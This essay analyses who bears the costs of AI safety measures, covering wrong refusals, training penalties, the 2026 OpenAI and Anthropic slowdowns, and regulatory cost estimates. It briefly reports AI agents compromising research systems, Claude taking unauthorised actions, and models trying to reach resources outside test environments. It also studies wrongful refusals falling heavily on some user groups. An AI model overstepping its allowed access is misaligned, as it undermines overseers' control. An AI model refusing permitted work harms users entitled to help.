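A safeguard burdens honest users less when they can easily switch to another model, but it also prevents less misuse. If a biologist can get the same answer from a free model in four minutes, so can someone planning an attack. The safeguard does most to stop attackers when no other model can do the task, which is also when honest biologists have no alternative. Assuming that biologists can easily switch but attackers can't makes the safeguard look too good, and the opposite assumption makes it look too bad.

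### Why the developer's accounts miss the loss

A developer's accounts reflect a user's loss only if the user leaves, pays less or costs more to serve. A biologist with a monthly subscription who loses an afternoon to refusals still pays the same amount. So does the programmer in the earlier example, unless the company pays per use, in which case each retry adds to the developer's revenue.

Users can also pay for a refusal. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before Claude has written anything. It says wrong blocks are rarest in biology and the two other categories where it charges this way. If a weaker model then takes over, the user pays separately for that answer at the weaker model's rates, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Apart from the computing used,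 the charge for a wrongly blocked request is a transfer from the user to Anthropic. The lost answer is a cost to society that appears in neither party's accounts.

The refusal rate is a poor substitute for these missing accounts, because an average can hide a heavy loss to a small group. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests and wrongly refuses 380 of them, or 0.38%. If the refusals are spread evenly, each user loses about one request in 263 and may hardly notice. But if all 380 refused requests came from chemists, who sent only 1,000 requests in total, the chemists lose 38% of their requests.

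The rate of wrong refusals can also fall because users who were refused have left. If half of those chemists leave, the model wrongly refuses 190 of the remaining 99,500 requests, and the rate falls to 0.19%. The developer loses a few subscriptions but reports that wrong refusals have halved.

Developers can overlook a group because of its language as well as its profession. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused only 16 times (0.44%), but 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. It refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili, 2% in Zulu and none in English. The numbers are small, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused just 0.06% overall, but a developer who tested GPT-4o only in English would have seen no refusals.

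To find losses like these, a developer needs refusal rates for each group of users and some idea of what the refused work was worth. It also needs to survey people who have stopped using the model or learned not to ask it certain things.

### When safety makes a model more useful

Some safety training makes a model more valuable to its users, so the penalty is zero or negative. Customers preferred InstructGPT even though it scored lower on some tests, and their choices are a better guide to value than test scores. This is good evidence that such training can add value, although the comparison did not cover content restrictions.

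More recent models offer similar gains. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to ignore users' explicit limits or try to access resources outside its test environment. A company that leaves a model to work unattended would probably pay extra for this improvement, and might see it simply as better quality. Anthropic didn't estimate how much the improvement was worth to customers.

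Sun and colleagues' formula counts every improvement as zero. If a model gains 5 points on one test and loses 5 on another, its average score doesn't change, but applying the formula to each test and averaging the results would give a tax of 2.5 points.

Researchers disagree about how common penalties are. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a penalty that training on safety data "will inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The later view fits the newer results better. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic text to the material a model first learns from improved its alignment with only a marginal effect on its general abilities.

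Some of the strongest evidence that making a model safer makes it less helpful comes from AI agents, which use tools and take actions for people. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compared many ways of training them. Safer agents were less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training for both goals at once only moved the agents along the same line.

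Yet the training data included agents that did well on both safety and helpfulness. One simple strategy was to gather information and then offer the user clear options without acting on any of them, which usually earned a perfect score for safety and a high one for helpfulness. The training failed to teach this strategy, so better methods might remove much of the penalty. Sun and colleagues' method did so for reasoning, and it also reduced wrong refusals.

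Better methods can't prevent all of the lost usefulness, because some safeguards work by withholding something that certain users want. A bank that uses Claude to answer customers loses nothing when Anthropic blocks advanced virology, and may prefer a model that avoids the subject. A virologist loses useful help no matter how accurate the classifier is, and benefits only as one of the many people the block protects.

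## What does a delay cost, and who bears it?

A delay withholds a new model from everyone, including people whose requests no safeguard would block. The developer loses revenue and some of its lead over rivals, users wait longer for better services, and benefits such as new medicines reach people later.

How much revenue the developer loses depends on whether its next model is delayed too. Suppose a model would earn $50 million a week for a year, until its successor replaces it. If the model comes out six weeks late and the successor arrives on time, the company loses $300 million. If the successor is also six weeks late, the model still sells for a full year, and the company's main loss is the interest on revenue that arrives later. At 10% a year, that is about $30 million, plus similar interest on the revenue from every later model that is delayed.

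The profit a developer loses to its rivals is largely a transfer. Users lose only the difference in value between the new model and the best one they already have. If a programmer saves four hours a week with the current model and would save five with the new one, the programmer loses six hours over a six-week delay.

Some of the people who lose most from a delay may never use the model. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He still argues in the essay for slowing AI down. A developer's accounts don't include deaths like his father's. But a model that arrives six weeks late doesn't necessarily delay a cure by six weeks, since clinical trials can take years whatever model the researchers use.

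The benefit to weigh against these losses is what the developer learns in the extra time, which depends on how long problems take to show up. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, notes that some problems in more capable models, such as those involving long tasks, memory or many models working together, are harder to find in short tests. If a fault takes 30 days to appear, a 14-day delay causes all the losses of waiting and still misses the fault.

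### OpenAI's slowdown in summer 2026

On July 20, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

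On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. An internal policy already committed the company to pausing development once abilities reached that level. On August 18, OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

OpenAI said its new security standards had come at "great cost" but gave no amount. It used part of the delay to remove shared services that an attacker might exploit, and to run smaller training experiments to see how its models behaved before starting the large one.

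OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the August restrictions. The restrictions may have kept users waiting for most of that time or hardly at all. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the release date had been unclear even before the slowdown, so the delay can't be measured against a planned date.

The effect on computing is easier to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after August 7, computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed.

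The three percentages are enough to work out Astra's share. If A is the computing that Astra-class models used before the restrictions and B is what other models used, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

B is therefore about 2.9 times A, and Astra-class models had about 25% of the total. For every 1,000 chips, the change looks like this:

| Chips | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 | −151 |
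| Other models | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

The gross displacement was about 15% of the computing, and the net displacement was about 2%. The loss to OpenAI's research probably lies between them, because the chips moved to work that the company had previously considered less valuable. If that work was worth 70% as much per chip, OpenAI lost the equivalent of 61 chips of Astra work (151 − 0.7 × 128), or about 6%.

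The 2% doesn't measure the whole summer's slowdown, because OpenAI had already cut its reinforcement learning sharply after July 20 and the August comparison starts from that reduced level. In the weeks before August 7, most of the computing for Astra-class experiments went to testing safety and security improvements, so some of the 59.2% may have been safety work rather than lost progress on capabilities.

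The Next Web took the figures as a sign that a restriction achieves little when computing can go elsewhere. That is fair if the danger comes from the general pace of AI research, since a 2% cut in computing delays that research very little. But OpenAI considerably reduced any danger specific to Astra while continuing most of its research.

Anthropic also slowed down that summer, after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company paused some training environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. Customers bore part of that cost, which a count of chips would not include.

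### Anthropic's delay and the proposed waiting period

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a model, from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Current Claude models stayed available.

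Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it.

Investors don't seem to have expected a large loss. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Michael Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. This is weak evidence, since it covers only one morning and Amodei's essay contained other news.

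The cost of the delay also depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those six weeks refining them anyway. If so, the delay cost Anthropic little and barely slowed it down.

A six-week delay at one company may also barely change when advanced AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this figure was slightly too low. The delay has less effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

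Because this effect is small, the delay has smaller costs as well as smaller benefits. If advanced AI arrives three days later, the medical advances that depend on it might also arrive three days later, and the world gets three more days to prepare. But Anthropic still gets six more weeks to secure its systems before it trains this model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law under which a company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

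Under the proposed wait, a company could sell its new model on the first day, but its researchers would have to work with an older one. Customers would lose nothing until later models were delayed. Other versions of the wait would affect these groups differently. The version annawang prefers would ban all internal use except safety testing until a set number of days after the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. A rule that also blocked public release would make customers wait from the start.

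Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how far such waits would postpone more advanced AI:

| Wait | Lifland: AI research fully automated | Lifland: nearly all white-collar work automated | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months later (for 60–90 days) | 126 days later |

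The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, and each model helps build the next. But research continues during a wait, because the company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also assumed that the law would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which he called generous.

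The mathematician Olle Häggström thought a 14-day wait was far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog. If a short wait does little for safety, its low cost is a weak argument for it.

### Why companies prefer to delay together

A company that delays alone loses customers to its rivals, but if all the companies delay, customers have no better model to switch to. Suppose companies A and B are both about to release better models. Over six weeks, each model would earn its maker an extra $100 million in profit and give users $200 million in benefits beyond what they pay.

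If only A delays, it gives up the $100 million and also loses $200 million in profit from existing customers who switch to B. B gains $260 million from those customers and from part of the new business A would have won. Users lose $50 million, because switching takes effort and B's model doesn't suit everyone.

| In $ million | Only A delays | Both delay |
|---|---|---|
| A's profit | −300 | −100 |
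| B's profit | +260 | −100 |
| Users' lost benefits | −50 | −400 |
| Total, before any gain in safety | −90 | −600 |

If A delays alone, it loses $300 million, but most of that goes to B, and the total cost is $90 million. If B delays too, A loses $100 million, but the total cost rises to $600 million, most of it borne by users, because nobody gets a new model.

A shared delay should also do more for safety, because when A waits alone, many of its customers use B's new model and face whatever risks it has. To justify the extra $510 million cost, the shared delay has to prevent at least $510 million more in expected losses than A's delay alone would.

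AI companies have asked for shared delays. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", Axios reported in September. Legality matters because an agreement between competitors to hold back better products could break competition law, which exists partly to protect customers from losses like the $400 million in the example. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web.

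A lost lead can be more than a transfer from A to B. If B is less careful than A, helping B get ahead makes an accident more likely, and the people an accident would harm bear that risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave the example of a company that thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly itself, but only 60% if someone else does. By that estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. Amodei makes a similar argument about authoritarian states. But every company can tell itself that all its rivals are less careful, and at most one can be right.

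### Gan's model of who should pay

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a company should take the computing power for extra safety research from customers or from research that makes models more capable.

Li Gan, an economist, starts with a company that uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Over 18 months at full speed, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. Gan sets the chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that period at 75%, based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%.

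The risk in any month is

(risk from having a model this capable + risk from each advance × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Some of the risk grows with the time spent at each level of capability, so a company that slows down adds to it. The rest depends on how far the AI advances, and slowing down doesn't change its total. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk.

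Gan measures the cost of safety by the services that customers lose. He assumes that the value of these services grows with the square root of the computing power used to provide them, so the first cuts hurt customers least. A regulator may take away up to 11.5% of the services customers would have received over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth at the average rate. It may also delay each advance in capability by up to 12 months.

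If customers provide all of the extra computing, their share can fall from 45% to 35.2%:

1 − √(35.2 / 45) ≈ 11.5%

Safety research then gets 14.8% instead of 5%, and no advance in capability is delayed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%.

Using more of the safety computing early reduces the chance of catastrophe further for the same loss of services. In the best plan of this kind that Gan tested, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing, its share falls back to 5% halfway through the rise in capability, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. Early safety knowledge helps for the rest of the period, and customers lose less at the start because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

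The same plan reduces a starting risk of 25% to 14%. In both cases, it removes about half of H, which is Gan's total of the monthly risks. H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Taking computing from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days for each percentage point moved to safety. Safety knowledge then has more time to build up, so the same amount of safety research reduces risk by 25% more than if the computing had come from customers. But customers also wait longer for better models and for the computing that capability research will free up when the period ends.

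The cheaper source of extra safety computing therefore depends on what share of the company's computing customers could still use afterwards. Gan finds that customers are the cheaper source if that share is above 63.5%, and that the company should also take some from capability research if it is lower. For example, all the extra computing should come from customers if they could still use 95%, but only part of it if they could still use 45%.

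If capability research starts with more than 64% of the computing, slowing it is cheaper no matter how much customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing to go public that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. This suggests taking the computing from research. But the 73% includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so research's share may be below 64%. The 64% threshold also depends on Gan's assumptions. It falls to 36.5% if customers value every unit of computing equally, and rises above 100% if extra computing loses its value much faster than Gan assumed.

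These are results of a scenario, not estimates of the real chance of catastrophe. The risks at full speed and the assumption that safety research works well both come from judgements. For the effect of safety research, Gan supposes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

The model also leaves out many people's losses. It has no prices or profits, so the developer and its investors lose nothing in it. A rival appears only as the reason for the 12-month limit, so its gains are missing. Gan combines all customers into one index, which doesn't show whether a hospital or a games company gives up the computing. The only harm to outsiders that the model includes is the chance of losing control of AI. It omits people harmed by smaller accidents or misuse, and patients who would benefit from a customer's new drug.

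### The people who would die waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people who are alive now and makes a strong case that delay is harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during an operation but will die without it.

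Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch with probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is this high because the gain in lifespan is enormous. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, which is still a very high risk to accept.

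The more useful comparison is between launching now and launching after more safety work. If people face a constant risk of death and have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. If a year of safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, someone alive today has roughly an 83% chance of reaching the better future by waiting (0.975 × 0.85), compared with 80% by launching now, so waiting is worth it. If the work only cuts the risk from 5% to 4%, waiting lowers that chance from 95% to about 94%, so launching now is better.

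Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, and that launching immediately is often best when the risk is low. An early launch is also favoured when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. Valuing future years less makes longer delays better, unless life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly until the AI is ready and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

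About 170,000 people die each day, or 7.1 million in six weeks. If Anthropic's delay postponed a cure for everything by six weeks, few safety measures would ever have led to more deaths. If it postponed the cure by two or three days, as Lifland estimates, the figure would be 340,000 to 510,000 deaths. Both figures are upper limits, since even a superintelligence couldn't prevent every death from its first day.

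The constant 2.5% also overstates the harm of short delays. The 170,000 daily deaths total about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the year of work that cuts the risk from 5% to 4% is just worth waiting for, because 0.992 × 0.96 is slightly more than 0.95. People's risk of dying rises as they age, so the lower figure makes less difference over longer delays.

Counting only life-years also means treating a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the rest. Many people who might consider the first would find the second monstrous. Someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic has to explain why the two should count equally, or give extra weight to how the deaths come about.

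People also care about things other than the length of their own lives. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant said they wanted their children to be happy and the world not to end, and wanted to live in a world they understand. The person who replied accepted that concern for children favours a longer wait, but pointed out that concern for elderly parents favours a shorter one.

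Häggström, who is 58, objected as one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom counts. In *Full speed ahead*, he worried that AI would kill him before he turned 65, and called arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent under present conditions. Existing people can lose decades of ordinary life as well as the chance of a much longer one, and they differ in how much ordinary life they would risk for that chance.

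Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, whose interests could justify a much longer delay. A note at the top of the LessWrong post says other important factors would also affect the best timing overall. Even without these considerations, his model doesn't show that AI companies have waited too long. When the initial risk is substantial and safety work makes steady progress, the best delay in the model is often years, while OpenAI paused for two weeks and Anthropic for at least six.

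## Whose costs do estimates of AI regulation count?

A law can require companies to test a model, report on it or explain its decisions. When governments estimate what such a law will cost, they mostly count hours of work at the companies that must comply. They seldom put a money value on the benefits to the people the law protects.

### California's 120 hours

In 2024, California's privacy regulator proposed rules under the state's consumer privacy law. Businesses would have to assess the risks before using personal information in ways that could seriously harm people's privacy. They would also have to let people opt out of having software make significant decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan, a home or a job. The rules would also require yearly cybersecurity audits.

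Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated the costs for the regulator. After talking to people in industry, they allowed 120 hours per business for a risk assessment. They averaged the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61) to get $56.40, so the cost per business was

120 × $56.40 = $6,768

They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law would need a risk assessment, so they calculated the total cost if 25%, 50% or 100% did and averaged the three results, which gave $207 million in the first year. For automated decisions, they assumed that a software developer would work four to six hours a day for 60 days, at $91.14 an hour. That came to $835 million in the first year, and they expected each later year to cost 15–30% as much. The whole package would cost $3.5 billion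 in its first year, including about $2 billion for the audits.

A full risk assessment usually takes several employees months to complete. Behnke and colleagues counted only 120 hours because they assumed that existing law already required businesses to weigh the benefits and harms of using personal information, so only the extra organising and record-keeping was new. Measuring costs against a baseline like this is the right method, but many businesses may not be complying with the older law. If one of them needs 600 hours to produce its first assessment, it spends about $33,800, but the official estimate includes only a fifth of that. Legally, the cost of the other 480 hours comes from the older law, even though the business would not have done that work without the new one.

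Behnke and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a ban on using personal information when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. They did not count the lost revenue as a cost, because such uses would already be illegal as unfair trade practices.

### A benefit that grew too fast

The only benefit Behnke and colleagues valued in dollars was a reduction in cybercrime, which they attributed to the audits and risk assessments. They estimated it at about $1.6 billion in the first year and $66.3 billion in 2036. They had no data for valuing the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, the part of the package closest to AI, so their estimate includes the $835 million cost of those rules but no benefit from them. The total leaves out, for example, what a tenant gains by learning why software rejected their application and getting the mistake corrected.

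The cybercrime figure was much too high. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a review for the California Chamber of Commerce, Genest and Williams (2024) traced most of the excess to one mistake. Losses from corporate data breaches had risen by about 529% between 2016 and 2023. Behnke and colleagues divided this increase by eight years to get 66% a year, then compounded that rate to forecast future losses. Growth of 66% a year would have multiplied losses by 35 over those seven years, but they had grown only about sixfold. The correct rate is 30% a year. With this and similar corrections, the forecast of business losses from cybercrime in 2036 falls from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

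To turn losses into benefits, Behnke and colleagues multiplied them by five, on the assumption that victims report only 20% of losses, and then assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the total. With the corrected forecast, the benefit in 2036 is

$9.2 billion × 5 × 0.126 ≈ $5.8 billion

Genest and Williams also doubted the other two numbers. The 20% came from a study of ransomware, which accounted for only 1% of the losses in 2023. The 12.6% came from an IBM report on what makes data breaches expensive, such as a shortage of security staff, which the rules didn't directly address.

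Even so, the audits and risk assessments could be worth their direct cost. Without the multiplication by five, the benefit in 2036 would be about $1.2 billion, while running costs could be as low as $339 million. At that cost, the rules would break even if they prevented just under 4% of reported losses. It is uncertain whether they would, because Genest and Williams found little research linking audits to fewer successful attacks.

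Genest and Williams also noticed a more basic inconsistency. Behnke and colleagues assumed that businesses already did most of what the rules required when estimating the cost of risk assessments, but assumed that the rules would change what businesses did when estimating the benefits. If businesses already weigh the risks properly, making them record their reasoning will prevent little crime, and if they don't, complying will take more than 120 hours. The audits may account for much of the benefit, and their cost was counted separately, but Behnke and colleagues did not separate the effect of the audits from that of the risk assessments.

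### Costs outside the paperwork

Behnke and colleagues left out companies with no employees in California, even though the rules apply to many that sell there. Genest and Williams thought including these companies could add several billion dollars to the first-year cost. Economists call the question of whose costs and benefits to count "standing". A state may reasonably decide not to count losses to the owners of a shop in Nevada. But if the shop stops selling to Californians, those customers have less choice and may pay more, and the state should count their losses.

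The wage figures were also too low, because employers pay for health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes on top of wages. Genest and Williams estimate this extra cost at 30% or more, which would add over $1 billion to the first-year cost. Businesses would also have to handle each opt-out request and keep a human process running for each kind of decision. These costs would continue for as long as people used the right to opt out.

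Genest and Williams's largest claim is weaker. They cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world output by 7%, worth about $400 billion a year to California by 2036, and argued that stifling even a small fraction of automated decision-making could cost tens of billions. A loss of $10 billion a year would be 2.5% of that gain. That might happen, but they offered no evidence of how much the rules would slow the use of AI. They also counted AI's benefits without subtracting any of its harms.

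### How California halved its estimate

When the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the rules in May 2025, the estimated first-year cost fell from about $3.5 billion to $1.2 billion, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). The revised rules also no longer regulated AI as such, National Law Review (2025) reported. In its final statement of reasons, the agency cut its estimate of the ten-year cost from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, including $621 million for risk assessments and $448 million for automated decisions.

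Part of the reduction came from requiring less work. The agency removed some of the required documentation and estimated that a risk assessment would take 10% fewer hours. Another part came from a change to the baseline that didn't save any business work. The agency decided that all businesses should already be using a recognised cybersecurity framework, so it cut its estimate of audit hours by 30% for every business.

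For automated decisions, the main change was the number of businesses covered. The revised rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and the agency expected them to apply to 5,233 businesses. If the cost per business stayed at about $27,300, the first-year cost fell 83%, from $835 million to $143 million.

Some people lost protection as a result. An applicant may no longer be able to opt out when a computer-generated score strongly influences a human's decision. Nobody had put a value on that right, so removing it appears in the figures as a pure saving. The narrower rule may still be better, if the right was worth less to people than it cost businesses, but we can't tell from the agency's figures.

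The estimated ten-year benefit rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, although the agency had weakened and delayed the audits. The estimate probably rose because the forecast now ended in 2037 instead of 2036. The benefit in the final year rose from $66.3 billion to $111 billion, and this 67% increase is very close to the mistaken growth rate for data breaches. The agency therefore seems to have kept the error that Genest and Williams had pointed out the previous November. Its forecast of 358,000 new jobs by 2037 probably depends on the same error, because the jobs in the economic model come largely from the savings on cybercrime.

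The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the official form for the final rules, separately lists the state's own costs of $44,625 for new web forms and $129,035 a year for staff work. The entry for costs to individuals is "Unknown passed on". If businesses recover their costs through higher prices, the public pays part of the $4.8 billion, and adding those higher prices to the total would count the same money twice.

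The form also makes the chosen rules look better than they should. The agency had considered two alternatives, one less strict than its rules and one stricter. The form lists the cost of one as $7.8 billion and the other as $19.6 billion, so even the cheaper alternative appears to cost more than the final rules. The agency had probably re-estimated the cost of its own proposal but not of the alternatives.

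The California Chamber of Commerce called the economic analysis "paper-thin" in a statement. The final rules took effect in January 2026, as Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains, but the duties on automated decisions do not start until January 2027.

### Rinehart's ten-year totals

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used California's original figures to suggest what AI laws might cost elsewhere. He put the ten-year cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion and that of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. He counted only costs to businesses, but added that the costs might be justified.

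These totals are about ten times too high. The official figures for risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. At the low end, ten years cost

$207 million + 9 × $31 million = $486 million

and at the high end $765 million. For automated decisions, the same sum gives $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion. Rinehart also discounted future costs by 2% a year, which should have made his totals slightly smaller than these.

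Rinehart seems to have counted the ten years twice. If someone adds up ten years of costs, treats the sum as the cost of each year, and then discounts those ten yearly amounts at 2%, the sum grows by a factor of about 9.16. This calculation reproduces his figures of $4.4 billion to $7.0 billion for risk assessments and $18.0 billion to $28.3 billion for automated decisions. It also reproduces his preferred estimates, which assume that every business covered by the privacy law must comply and are $8 billion to $12 billion for risk assessments and $31 billion to $49 billion for automated decisions. A correct calculation would put these at about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion and $3.2 billion to $4.9 billion.

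Some of Rinehart's criticisms of the official estimate still hold. Small businesses may have to hire consultants, and at the market rate he found for cybersecurity consultants, $148 an hour, a risk assessment would cost $17,760 instead of $6,768. His objection to averaging the three scenarios is weaker. He argued that a rule meant for every business should have a cost estimate for every business, but the rules never applied to every business, and the agency later expected only 10% to need to comply with the part on automated decisions.

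### Asking language models for the hours

Rinehart also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that each rule would take.

| Hours per business in the first year | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| US reporting rule for large models | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

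Rinehart concluded that governments may be systematically underestimating the burden. The evidence for the first year is mixed, since ChatGPT's range for automated decisions is mostly below the official one. For later years, all three models estimated higher costs than the official figures. Claude and Grok estimated that a risk assessment would take 150–240 hours a year, compared with 18–36 in the official estimate.

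The models may have estimated more work than the official figure covers. The official 120 hours are only the extra work beyond what existing law requires, while a compliance officer asked how long the job will take may well give the time for the whole job. The three models were also trained on much of the same text, so their estimates are not independent. Rinehart himself called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the models' answers as a gut check.

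He reported that, by Claude and Grok's estimates of the hours needed, risk assessments would cost $47 billion to $74 billion, ten times what California had estimated. Without the same double counting, these totals would be roughly $5 billion to $7 billion. They also assume that every business complies, while the official figure in his comparison was the average of the three scenarios. When both use the same assumption about compliance, the models' estimate is about six times the official one.

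### Reporting by the largest developers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the US reporting rule in the table under an executive order by President Biden. The rule would have required companies with very capable models or very large computing clusters to report to the bureau every quarter. The bureau estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total for between zero and 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15.

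Rinehart notes that the bureau didn't convert the 5,000 hours into money. At the $100.61 an hour that Behnke and colleagues used for a lawyer, they would cost about $503,000 a year, or $33,500 per company. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, objected that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, which is 17 to 24 times the $33,500 figure.

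Both figures are small for the companies concerned. Wan's higher figure, $815,500, is about 0.03% of the $3 billion OpenAI spent on computing for training in 2024. For 15 companies, it comes to $12 million a year. An estimate of hours can't show whether the reports would be worth $12 million, because that depends on what the government would do with them.

### Britain's model of the AI market

The UK government commissioned a much broader estimate. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) compares two hypothetical regulatory systems against a baseline of no new AI regulation from 2023 to 2032. In one, a new central regulator enforces rules like those in early drafts of the EU's AI Act. In the other, existing regulators handle AI in their own sectors.

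The consultants interviewed seven British AI companies, held a workshop with seven more, and spoke to one regulator and two AI experts. They don't list any consumers or consumer groups. They mainly measured the revenue of British companies that develop and sell AI.

Frontier Economics took the hours of compliance work from the study behind the European Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act, so the British and European estimates aren't independent. The European study had assumed that 10% of companies would sell high-risk systems, but Frontier Economics found no reasoning behind that number, and Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had also questioned it. The total cost of the high-risk rules is proportional to this share, so a share of 20% would double the cost. Frontier Economics replaced the 10% with a separate share for each sector, based on risk levels from the government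 department that had commissioned its work.

| Yearly cost per company under a central regulator | Small (2 products) | Medium (5 products) | Large (10 products) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells high-risk AI | £67,812 | £169,531 | £282,517 |
| Sells other AI that deals directly with people | £5,503 | £13,757 | £27,513 |

To predict which companies would close, the consultants assumed that each could pass half of its costs on to customers and that profits were 10% of revenue. In their model, a company closes if the remaining costs exceed its profit. A small company with two high-risk products would absorb about £33,900 a year, so it needs revenue of £339,000 to survive. A large one would absorb about £141,000 and need revenue of £1.4 million. Most large companies would easily exceed that, so small companies close most often in the model.

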